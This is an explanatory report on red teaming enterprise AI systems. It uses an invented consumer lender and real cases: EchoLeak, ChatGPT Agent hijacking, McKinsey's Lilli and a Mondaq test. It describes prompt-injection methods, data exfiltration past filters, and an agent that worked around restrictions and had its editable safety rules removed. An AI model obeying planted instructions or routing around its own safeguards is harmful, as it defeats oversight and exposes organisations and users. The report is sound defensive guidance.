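# Red Teaming High-Risk Enterprise AI Systems and Testing New Capabilities in Isolation

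## What is red teaming of an enterprise AI system, and when is a deployment high-risk?

Red teaming is a structured, authorised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its owner can fix the weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The testers may do exactly what an attacker would do, but it isn't a crime because the owner has agreed in writing to what they may attack and how far they may go. An enterprise AI system is an AI model that an organisation has connected to its own data, software and staff, such as a model that screens job applicants or one that answers customers from their account records.

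The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which testers often carry out in a controlled environment and with the developers. That definition doesn't mention an attacker, but NIST's entry for computer security in general, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, describes a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". A team that imitates a motivated attacker is more likely to find the flaws such an attacker would use than a team that only looks for flaws, which tends to find accidental failures.

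The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, where red meant the Soviet Union, to computing. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon also trained officers to argue against their own side's plans, so the term has long covered both imitating an enemy and questioning one's own assumptions.

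In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. They tried to get the models to give a confident wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, objects that events like this reduce red teaming to clever prompting. They leave out theft of the model, theft of the data it can reach, and every AI system that is not a language model. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, and to ask what the organisation did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions.

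An enterprise has good reason to agree with the critics. If it buys its model, the supplier can test that model, but only the enterprise can test what it has built around it. There is no settled method for red teaming, though. CSET (2025) reports that participants in a December 2024 workshop knew of no best practices, and that some practitioners doubt whether red teaming must be adversarial. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification for red teaming AI systems, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, since at least April 2025.

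### Four examinations of one lender

Take an invented consumer lender. Its assistant, which runs on a large language model, reads the documents that applicants upload, queries their credit records and writes a recommendation to approve or decline, with reasons. A loan officer reads the recommendation and decides. The lender now proposes a new capability: the assistant would send the decision to the applicant and release the funds itself. (A new capability is anything that enlarges what a deployed system can do, so a new model version, an extra data source or a wider permission would count too.)

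Suppose that the lender orders four examinations of the assistant as it stands today, with the officer still in place.

Penetration testers try to get past security features. NIST's entry on *penetration testing* describes assessors who work under specific constraints and often use real attacks on real systems and data. At the lender, they might find a fault in the upload page that lets one applicant open another's bank statements.

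The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark in its glossary as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. The result is usually a number. The lender could test the assistant on a thousand old applications with known answers and learn that it misreads the income of self-employed applicants in one case out of twenty.

Auditors compare what an organisation does with what its standards, policies and procedures require. They might find that a third of the files lack the reason that officers must record whenever they overrule the assistant.

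Red teamers start with an adversary's goal. In NIST's definition of a *red team exercise*, the target is the organisation's missions or business processes, which cover much more than its security features. The lender's business is lending to people who will repay, so the red team plays an applicant who won't. It finds that text placed in a bank statement, where no officer would notice it, changes the assistant's "decline" to an "approve" with plausible reasons, which the officer then signs. The attack works without a break-in. The benchmark score doesn't change, because nobody tampered with the old applications, and auditors would find every form in order.

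OpenAI's documentation page *Red teaming* makes a similar distinction between evaluations, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming, which tests it with adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. In practice the kinds of test overlap, and a red team at the lender would use the fault in the upload page if it found it. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that a system has none, and that people nonetheless hear "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee. A report without findings means only that those testers found nothing with the access and time they had.

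### The model and the system around it

The lender's supplier may have spent months attacking its own model and still have learned little about the lender's assistant. According to CSET, most red-teaming exercises cover a single model in isolation. Majumdar and colleagues call this micro-level red teaming and contrast it with macro-level red teaming, which covers the whole system from conception to retirement. The parts that a model-only test leaves out are mostly ordinary software and people.

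| Part of the system | At the lender | What a test of the model alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the developer's standing instructions to the model | The lending policy and the format of a recommendation | Whether an applicant's text can override the policy |
| Retrieved documents: text that software fetches while the system runs | Payslips, bank statements, pages of the policy manual | What happens when an outsider wrote part of the input |
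| Tools: functions that the model can call | The credit-record query and, under the proposal, the payment system | What a wrong output does once software carries it out |
| Memory: notes that persist from one session to the next | A summary of the applicant's earlier applications | Whether one doctored application affects later ones |
| Identities and permissions: the accounts under which the system acts | An account that can open any applicant's credit record | Whether an applicant can reach other people's records through the assistant |
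| Human approvers: people who must agree before an action takes effect | The loan officer | Whether the officer notices a bad recommendation |

The officer is the part of the system that testers can most easily forget. The officer formally makes the decision, but people tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias in its glossary. An officer who has seen two hundred sound recommendations in a row may not read the next one closely. A red team that tests only the model's output has not tested whether the approval step works.

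A model's test results can overstate or understate the risk of deploying it. A model that is very easy to manipulate may do little damage if it can only draft text for a careful reader. But access to a payment account may let even a model with an excellent record of refusing bad requests do a great deal of damage, because an instruction to pay a loan looks like ordinary work and the model has no obvious reason to refuse it.

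### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that acts over several steps by using tools such as a database, email or a payment system. NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems (2025) describes a loop in which the model produces an output, software acts on it, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. The lender's assistant is already a simple agent. It receives the system prompt and the applicant's documents, and it outputs a request for a credit record. Software runs the query and adds the record to the input, which the model uses to write its recommendation. Unwanted text in the documents can remain in the input until the last step, which under the proposal would be a payment.

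In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in text the model reads, in order to change what the model does. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct attack that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants the instructions in a document, email or web page that the system will later process. The doctored bank statement is an indirect injection because the officer is the user and the applicant is the third party. The harm falls on the lender. If the lender opened a chat window to applicants, they could also attack the system directly.

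*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a problem similar to the lender's. A recruiter's system scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides an instruction in the CV telling the system to approve it. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no separate channel for each, and predicts what comes next.

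The two government bodies differ on how to think about this flaw. NIST calls it similar to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes what a stranger typed into a web form. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Database engineers fixed the underlying problem with queries that keep data and commands separate whatever the data contains, and he doubts that anyone will manage the same for language models. NIST also advises designers to consider building systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But a security team that takes the analogy literally may look for a patch that, on David C's account, may never exist.

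He concludes that when a system has tools, an injection can do as much damage as handing the attacker those tools directly. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party has. An applicant may not release the lender's money, so by that rule the assistant should not be able to release it while an applicant's documents are in its input. The proposed capability, as the lender has described it, breaks the rule every time it runs.

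### Two meanings of high-risk

"High-risk" may refer to a legal category or to how bad a failure would be, and a system can be high-risk in one sense but not the other.

The best-known legal category of high-risk AI is in the European Union's AI Act. A system can qualify under Article 6 either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruiting and selecting staff and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. High-risk status brings legal duties, including testing. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III uses, such as when the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of their finances.

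The boundaries of the high-risk category are not yet settled. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for consultation in May 2026. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), they address human involvement and agentic systems. A lender that uses both an AI assistant and a loan officer would want guidance on both points.

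Practical severity is a matter of degree, and each organisation has to judge it for itself. It depends on how sensitive the data the system can access is, how much the system can do without human approval, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how many people a single fault would affect. The last factor is easy to underrate. A fault in the assistant can recur in every similar application, whereas a careless officer misjudges only the applicants they handle.

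A system's legal category under the Act doesn't always match the harm it can do. A furniture maker might let an agent read suppliers' emails, update their bank details and pay their invoices. The agent is not high-risk under the Act, because buying timber is not an Annex III use and the agent doesn't assess people. Yet one forged email could send a month of payments to a stranger, and the company may never recover the money. A village shop, on the other hand, might use software to score the five CVs it receives each year, while the owner reads all five and ignores the scores. That software falls within the legal category because it evaluates job candidates, but it can do almost no harm.

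The lender's assistant is already legally high-risk even though it only makes recommendations, because assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a listed purpose and the assistant profiles applicants to do it. Adding the new capability does not change this classification, so a compliance team that monitored only the legal category would miss the change.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate, and for distinguishing control over what a system can access from control over what it can do. In that work's own terms, the assistant would in practice move from recommendation through decision to execution in one release. It would read the same documents and query the same credit records as before, so a review of its data access would also find no change. But a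 doctored bank statement that today produces a bad recommendation, which an alert officer can reject, would produce a transfer to an account the applicant may empty within the hour.

Red-teaming that capability on the live system would mean paying out real money each time the testers succeeded. The alternative is an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, from which the system cannot affect production (the live setting, with real users and real effects), real data or outside parties. For the lender, that means invented applicants, made-up credit records and a payment service that logs each order but moves no money. The "controlled environment" in NIST's definition of AI red teaming need not be isolated in this sense, since testers can closely supervise an attack on a live system and still lose the money. A regulatory sandbox, which is a legal scheme for trying out a product under a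 regulator's supervision, does not provide this isolation either, because joining one puts no technical barrier between the assistant and the lender's bank account.

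## What have testers and attackers found in deployed AI systems?

Most public evidence about failures in deployed AI systems comes from testers, because attackers don't publish and their victims seldom do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest accounts, draws eight lessons from the more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had run on more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024.

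### What Microsoft's red team learned

SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (which add functions to other software), and 15% were copilots (assistants that work alongside a user). Most of Microsoft's evidence therefore concerns whole systems, which CSET says most red-teaming exercises don't cover.

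The eight lessons, in the team's own order, come to this:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people use it. A model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping a novelist.
2. Simple attacks work. Researchers have published many attacks that require calculations on a model's internals, but basic techniques often did just as well for Microsoft's testers, especially when they combined weaknesses in several parts of a system.
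3. Red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark covers harms that somebody has already defined, and a new capability may bring a harm that nobody has.
4. Automation covers more ground. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT generates attacks and scores the responses. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repetition also gives an idea of how often a failure occurs.
5. Automation doesn't replace people. A model can recognise hate speech, but it takes an expert to judge a dangerous answer about medicine.
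6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. Testers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and they often can't tell why the model produced it.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, prompt injection among them.
8. The work never ends. Defenders can only raise the cost of an attack, ideally above what the attacker stands to gain.

Some evidence from real attackers supports the claim about simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 suspicious web pages that had got past an AI phishing detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo, and none had used the sophisticated mathematics common in the research literature.

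Otherwise these conclusions rest on experience rather than measurement. Microsoft has published how its operations divided between security and harmful content, but not how often it found a problem. It also chose which cases to describe. The record stops in October 2024, before products such as ChatGPT Agent existed. One finding from the team's tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models has probably become more important since then. The larger models generally followed instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak, so an enterprise that switches to a more capable model can't assume it will be harder to attack.

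One of the report's five case studies involves a flaw outside the AI model. The team tested a generative AI application that processes video and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to make the application's server send requests to internal resources that outsiders can't normally reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. Testing the model alone could not have found this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access.

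Such flaws were evidently not rare. According to the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk about the red team's work, prompt injection gets all the attention, but traditional security failures still have "top billing". One of its examples is login credentials left in a Copilot's source code.

Another case study in the report involves no attacker. Testers posed as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm, and held conversations of several turns with a chatbot to see how it responded. The weakness they were looking for lies in the model's training, so a test of the model alone could find it if the test goes beyond one question and someone who knows the subject reads the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't publish how the chatbot responded. They name the possible harm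 to the user's mental health and describe guidelines for such tests, which they are still writing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

They also argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it, but that most safety research assumes an attacker. The lender from the previous section could easily make the same mistake. If it gave applicants a chat assistant, some of them would be frightened and deep in debt, and a red team that posed only as fraudsters would not discover what the assistant tells such applicants.

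### Weaknesses that are dangerous in combination

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how an AI weakness can make a conventional software flaw worse. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser, runs code and can read outside sources such as a user's Google Drive (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities of the traditional kind and at first thought them useless to an attacker because the product's other security measures would block their use. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, NIST's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The combination got past the security measures about 50% of the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer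 systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

A test of the model alone might have shown that attackers could hijack the agent, but not that this would give them control of a computer. A conventional penetration test might have found the two software flaws and dismissed both as unexploitable, as CAISI nearly did. CAISI got further because its team knew both fields. This is OpenAI's own account, though, and it doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50%.

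The UK AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to OpenAI's post. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the models that monitor for harmful content. Others concerned product configurations that let malicious content pass in or out without triggering moderation. The institute had help that real attackers lack, such as inside knowledge of the safeguards and an exemption from account bans.

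In a July 2026 article on Mondaq, security practitioners describe a test of a consumer assistant, the kind of agent that handles email and calendars. Using only the chat interface that every customer has, they gained lasting administrator-level control of the environment in which the agent ran and removed its safety rules.

The assistant could run commands on its own machine by design, and its developers had told it to be resourceful and to act without waiting for permission. When a restriction blocked something the testers had asked for, the assistant tried other routes until one worked. Its safety rules were ordinary text files that its account had permission to edit, so the testers removed them. The article also lists other faults that recur in such products, including passwords and keys that any process on the machine can read, and cloud accounts with far more authority than the product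 needs.

As a proof of concept, the testers then had the agent write a message with a hidden injection meant to hijack another user's agent. They also had it draft a plan for attacking its own surroundings but did not carry it out. The evidence that they controlled the one environment is therefore stronger than the evidence of harm to other customers. The testers don't identify the product, so outsiders can't check any of these findings.

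A test of the model alone could have shown that it helps with requests it should refuse, which was part of this failure. But the same model would have been much less useful to the testers if it had run under an account that could not edit its own rules or read the keys.

### EchoLeak: an attack by email

In both of those tests, the attacker needed fairly close access to the agent. To exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attacker needed only a user's email address.

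Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files that they can open. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions and include confidential information in its answer in a form that sent the information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything, or even open the email. Microsoft wrote that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network", a description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

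*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot that failed one after another, though any of them could have stopped the leak. A classifier that looks for injected instructions took the email for ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise every kind of link. Finally, a list of approved websites limited where the answer could load content from, but one of the approved Microsoft services would itself fetch content from an outside address.

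Testing the model alone could have shown that it sometimes obeys text in a document it retrieves, but not that the confidential data would leave the company, because that depended on the filter and the list of approved websites.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports a similar claim by the researchers who found it. It was real-world in that the researchers attacked a product companies were using, but Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the public announcement on 11 June.

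The absence of known victims doesn't prove much, because an attack can leave no trace with the victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a related flaw that affected OpenAI's Deep Research when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no sign of the theft in its own logs.

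Customers couldn't have fixed EchoLeak themselves either, because only Microsoft hosts Copilot. Microsoft states this in its entry in the public vulnerability register, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*. In a later advisory for a 2026 information-disclosure flaw in Copilot, Microsoft again told customers that they didn't need to do anything. That's convenient, but a company's protection against the next such flaw depends mostly on what it lets Copilot read.

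Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. He argues that they become possible whenever one system has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An enterprise can check for that combination before an attack. The lender's assistant already has the first two, and the proposed letters to applicants would add the third. A doctored bank statement might then cause the assistant to include someone else's credit record in a decision letter. Both the payment and the letter are therefore dangerous, and the letter needs its own test.

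### Lilli: an old flaw beneath a new system

The best-documented enterprise case of 2026 was an attack that did not involve tricking a model. The target was Lilli, the internal AI platform that consultants at McKinsey use to search the firm's research and discuss their work. On 28 February 2026, a security start-up called CodeWall pointed an autonomous hacking agent at Lilli, on its own initiative and without credentials. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and change the whole production database within two hours.

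The cause was SQL injection, the decades-old flaw compared with prompt injection in the previous section. CodeWall's agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where the platform accepts requests from other software. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of these passed part of a stranger's request to the database as a command. CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files.

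It also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall didn't change them, but it points out that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request and altered the advice that thousands of consultants received. A test of the model would have found nothing wrong, and its results would no longer have been valid once somebody changed the prompts. The lender's red team should therefore check both who can edit the assistant's system prompt and whether an applicant's text can override it.

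McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have reached. Kiledjian (2026), who assessed the public record from outside, finds the vulnerability credible but says the evidence doesn't fully support the claimed scope of the impact. CodeWall also counts 57,000 user accounts, which it describes as every employee on the platform, but says the firm has just over 43,000 employees. Former staff might account for the difference, but CodeWall doesn't say so.

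D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that this was an application security failure that happened to reach an AI system. He is right about the cause, but this description understates the consequence. The same flaw in an ordinary document archive would have exposed the documents, but here it also gave outsiders a way to change what the system told its users.

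Two other recent cases are similar. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in ServiceNow, whose software companies use to run internal services. It let someone without an account impersonate a user and do anything that user was allowed to do. The fix included an update to ServiceNow's AI agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes a weakness that the security firm Zenity Labs found in ChatGPT Workspace Agents. An employee who fell for one phishing message could have unknowingly created an agent inside the company that the attacker controlled. The weakness was of a kind familiar in web security, in which a website accepts a request the user never meant to send.

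The companies' response times are consistent with David C's argument. McKinsey only had to close its open endpoints, and did so the day after CodeWall wrote to it. OpenAI dealt with CAISI's findings within a business day, perhaps because closing the software flaws was enough to break the combination. ServiceNow needed a week, according to the timeline published by AppOmni, which found the flaw. Microsoft, which had to work on the barriers around the model, took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Four cases can't establish a rule, and the products differ in size.

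### Why vendors' percentages are weak evidence

None of these cases shows how common such failures are. Firms that sell security testing sometimes report the percentage of AI applications they tested that had at least one critical finding, but such figures deserve little weight.

The applications belong to the firm's clients, who aren't a representative sample. A company may order a test because a launch is near or because something has already gone wrong. The percentage could be too high because companies with good red teams of their own may never hire the firm, or too low because the most careless companies may not hire it either. Readers can't tell which effect is larger.

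"Critical" doesn't have a fixed meaning either, even when everyone uses the same scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both used the same version of the same public scoring system, and both agreed that the attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. A survey would list Copilot among the applications with a critical finding if it relied on Microsoft's score, but not if it relied on the database's. A vendor that doesn't publish its definition of "critical" has even more freedom to decide what counts.

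The share of applications with "at least one" critical finding also depends on how large the applications are and how long they are tested. Suppose each component, such as a login page or a database connection, independently has a 5% chance of containing a critical flaw. An application with five components then has a 23% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵), and an application with twenty has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰), though both are built with equal care. A vendor that tests larger systems, or tests for longer and so misses less, will report a higher percentage than a competitor even if the quality of the engineering is the same.

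Vendors also have something to sell. The Decoder notes that CodeWall's post doubles as an advertisement for its testing platform, and reports Kiledjian's criticism that the post blurs the line between having access to data and taking it. Every finding in a survey can have the same hidden ambiguity. A vendor's percentages would be more useful if it also published how it obtained the applications, what rule it used for severity, how long it spent on each application, and how many of its findings the owners confirmed. McKinsey, which owns Lilli, did confirm the flaw there, and its short statement is better evidence than any of CodeWall's totals.

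## What should the scope of a red-team exercise contain?

The scope of a red-team exercise is a written statement of what the exercise tests, which attackers and harms it covers, what access the testers have, and what limits apply. Testers without a written scope tend to test what they know best. A team of jailbreak specialists might spend ten days getting the lender's assistant to write offensive poems, and the lender still wouldn't know whether it can trust the assistant with access to its bank account.

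The lender from the previous sections needs to know this because it wants the assistant to send decisions to applicants and release funds without a loan officer. Suppose it has paid for ten days of testing on an isolated copy of the system.

### From the decision to the retest

The lender should start with the decision that the results will inform, which here is whether the assistant may release funds without an officer's approval and, if so, up to what amount. The question has to be narrow enough for a finding to change the answer. Asking whether the assistant is secure is no use, because no exercise can prove that it is. The lender should also write down who will decide and by what date. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a mere performance if the organisation has no process for turning findings into improvements. Findings are also of little use if they arrive after the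 launch.

The scope should next list the harms to test for. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that everyone with a stake in a system should agree on what it must never do, as well as on what they want from it. "The assistant must never pay out a loan that the lending policy forbids" gives testers a specific target, unlike "the assistant must lend responsibly." The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security, recommends asking the system's owners what they are afraid of losing, and gives the theft of a custom model as an example. The lender rents its model, so it has more reason to worry about the money in its payment account, the credit records and the system prompt that contains its lending policy.

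Then the lender has to ask who could cause each harm. There are at least four kinds of attacker to consider:

- An outsider has no account and can reach only the public pages.
- A customer, here an applicant, can upload documents and read the decision.
- An insider, such as an employee or contractor, can change settings or open records.
- The author of a document that the system reads may be none of these. A dishonest broker could doctor the payslips of an honest applicant who knows nothing about it.

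The scope should include insiders, whom most AI experts leave out, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Because some harms need no attacker, OWASP wants testers to take the view of an affected user as well as an adversary. For example, the assistant might refuse a creditworthy applicant because her payslips are in Polish.

The scope should also record what each attacker knows. A real applicant can't see the system prompt, but the testers might get a copy to save time. For systems deeply embedded in a business, OWASP suggests a grey-box test, in which the testers have some inside knowledge, or an assumed-breach test, which starts as if the attacker had already got in. Either can be a sensible use of ten days. But if an attack works only because the testers have read the prompt, the lender learns less about what an ordinary applicant could do.

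The system boundary is a list of everything that the testers may attack, everything that they may not, and everything that a simulation will replace. For the lender, the list should cover each system prompt, retrieved document, tool, memory store, account and person involved. It should also record versions, because if the supplier updates the model in the second week, the first week's results describe the old version. Each exclusion needs a reason, because a real attacker won't respect the boundary. The lender has good reason to exclude the credit bureau's servers, since the bureau owns them. Having tested the upload page last year is a weaker reason to exclude it if the page has changed since.

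The rules of engagement limit what testers may do inside that boundary. The lender's might read as follows:

- Testers use only invented applicants and never open a real customer's record.
- They don't attack the credit bureau or the model supplier, because the lender can't give permission on another company's behalf.
- They don't try to deceive individual employees unless the head of personnel has agreed in writing.
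- If a real name appears in the test system, or a payment order reaches the real bank, they stop and phone a named person at once.
- They hand over their records at the end and delete their own copies within thirty days.

OWASP adds deconfliction, which means making sure the organisation's defenders can tell a tester from a real attacker. If they can't, they may waste time responding to the test or, worse, dismiss a real attack as part of it.

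Success criteria are harder to write for an AI system than for ordinary software. A tester who obtains an administrator's password has clearly succeeded, but a language model makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. OWASP asks how anyone can distinguish those mistakes from the effect of an attack when the model is right about 90% of the time. On the lender's benchmark, the assistant misread the income of one in twenty self-employed applicants. If a self-employed tester with a doctored bank statement gets a loan, the cause may be the doctoring or the usual error. The testers should therefore run the same application with and without the planted text and count only the difference. The next section covers how often they have to repeat this.

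The lender should fix its severity levels before testing as well. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database rated EchoLeak differently on the same scale, and neither had a product launch riding on the answer. A head of lending who has promised the new service by Christmas will find it hard to call anything critical in December. OWASP recommends that the legal, risk and security teams agree beforehand on thresholds and on who hears about a serious finding. The lender might settle on three levels, based on the damage that a flaw could plausibly do before anyone notices:

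- Critical: a loss of more than €50,000, or harm to more than 100 people.
- High: a loss of more than €5,000, or serious harm to one person.
- Moderate: anything smaller that still disrupts the business.

The lender chose these figures for itself, and a hospital would need quite different ones. In either case, nobody should be able to change the figures once the results are in.

Finally, the lender should name a person responsible for fixing each component inside the boundary and reserve some of that person's time, because red teamers usually don't fix what they find, as OWASP notes. It should also set aside money for a retest that repeats the original attack, tries variations of it, and checks that the system still does its ordinary work, because Majumdar and colleagues point out that a fix can introduce new problems. For example, a filter that rejects statements with hidden text might also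 unfairly reject the badly scanned payslips of honest applicants. Microsoft recommends several rounds of attack and repair, which it calls "break-fix" cycles. A budget for ten days of testing with no reserve covers only the attack half of one cycle.

The order of these steps isn't strict. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts objectives and scope before the study of the system and its threats, which is reasonable because nobody can study everything. But the lender may discover on the second day that the assistant has access to a database nobody had mentioned. The lender should therefore allow revisions to the scope, provided that the same people sign them and the old version stays on file.

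### Microsoft's scheme and two published guides

Microsoft's red team describes each attack in five parts. The *system* is the whole model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. The *tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps needed to reproduce it. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

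In the doctored bank statement case, the system is the assistant together with the loan officer, and the actor is an applicant who won't repay. The tactic is to put instructions to the model in an uploaded document. The weakness is that the model can't reliably tell the lender's instructions from the applicant's text. The impact is a bad recommendation, which the officer signs.

For anyone considering a new capability, the most useful part of the scheme is probably that it separates weakness from impact. If the lender removes the officer, the impact gets worse but the actor, tactic and weakness stay the same. A team that had filed the finding only as "prompt injection, medium" might not notice that it needs a new rating.

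The scheme can also describe failures that involve no attacker. For the applicant with Polish payslips, the actor is an honest customer, the procedure is an ordinary application, and the impact is a wrongful refusal. But the scheme leaves out three things that a scope needs: a severity level, limits on what testers may do, and the person who has to fix the flaw.

OWASP's guide covers much more of the exercise. It divides testing into four phases, which cover the model itself, the prompts and filters around it, the rest of the software, and the interaction with people and other AI systems in use. It also covers reporting, repair and retesting. The fourth phase includes testing whether staff trust the system too much, which a purely technical scope would miss. At the lender, testers could slip a few absurd recommendations into an officer's queue and see how many the officer signs.

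The guide's weakness is its breadth. The checklists contain well over a hundred items, mostly a few words each, and OWASP describes them as a concise list of techniques rather than worked-out methods. A lender with ten days can't do them all. OWASP advises starting with the applications that are most critical to the business, handle sensitive data or guide high-stakes actions, and adds that internal applications may be less risky than public ones. This helps an organisation choose which system to test, but is less useful for choosing among harms within one system. An organisation that ranks harms by business impact alone could put unfair refusals near the bottom, because they mostly harm the applicants.

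The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025), which deals only with agents. It sets out twelve categories of threat, several of which apply directly to the lender. One is "checker-out-of-the-loop", which Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) explains as getting past safety checks or human oversight during sensitive actions. This would include an applicant making the assistant skip an approval step. "Impact chain and blast radius" concerns how far the damage from one compromised agent spreads. Others cover an agent's memory, its goals, the documents it relies on, and whether anyone can trace what it did.

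Huang states that the guide doesn't build a threat model, rank risks or explain how to fix anything, and that it gives little space to conventional application security or to weaknesses of the model alone. These omissions make sense in a guide that experienced testers will use alongside others, but it would be risky to use it as the only basis for a scope. The flaw at McKinsey was a conventional one beneath an AI platform, and a team that tested only the twelve agent categories could have missed it.

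OWASP's guide, published four months earlier, already listed the same twelve categories by name as work in progress, and the Cloud Security Alliance developed its guide jointly with an OWASP project. Because the two guides are not independent, their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete, though it shows that many practitioners found the list useful.

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page also announces a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which describes an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the phases run from planning and scoping, which includes the rules of engagement, to repair. In the last phase, the team adds each successful attack to the tests that run automatically whenever the software changes, and writes a rule to detect the attack in live use. The lender's tests would therefore try the doctored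 bank statement again whenever its supplier released a new version of the model, rather than only once. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026.

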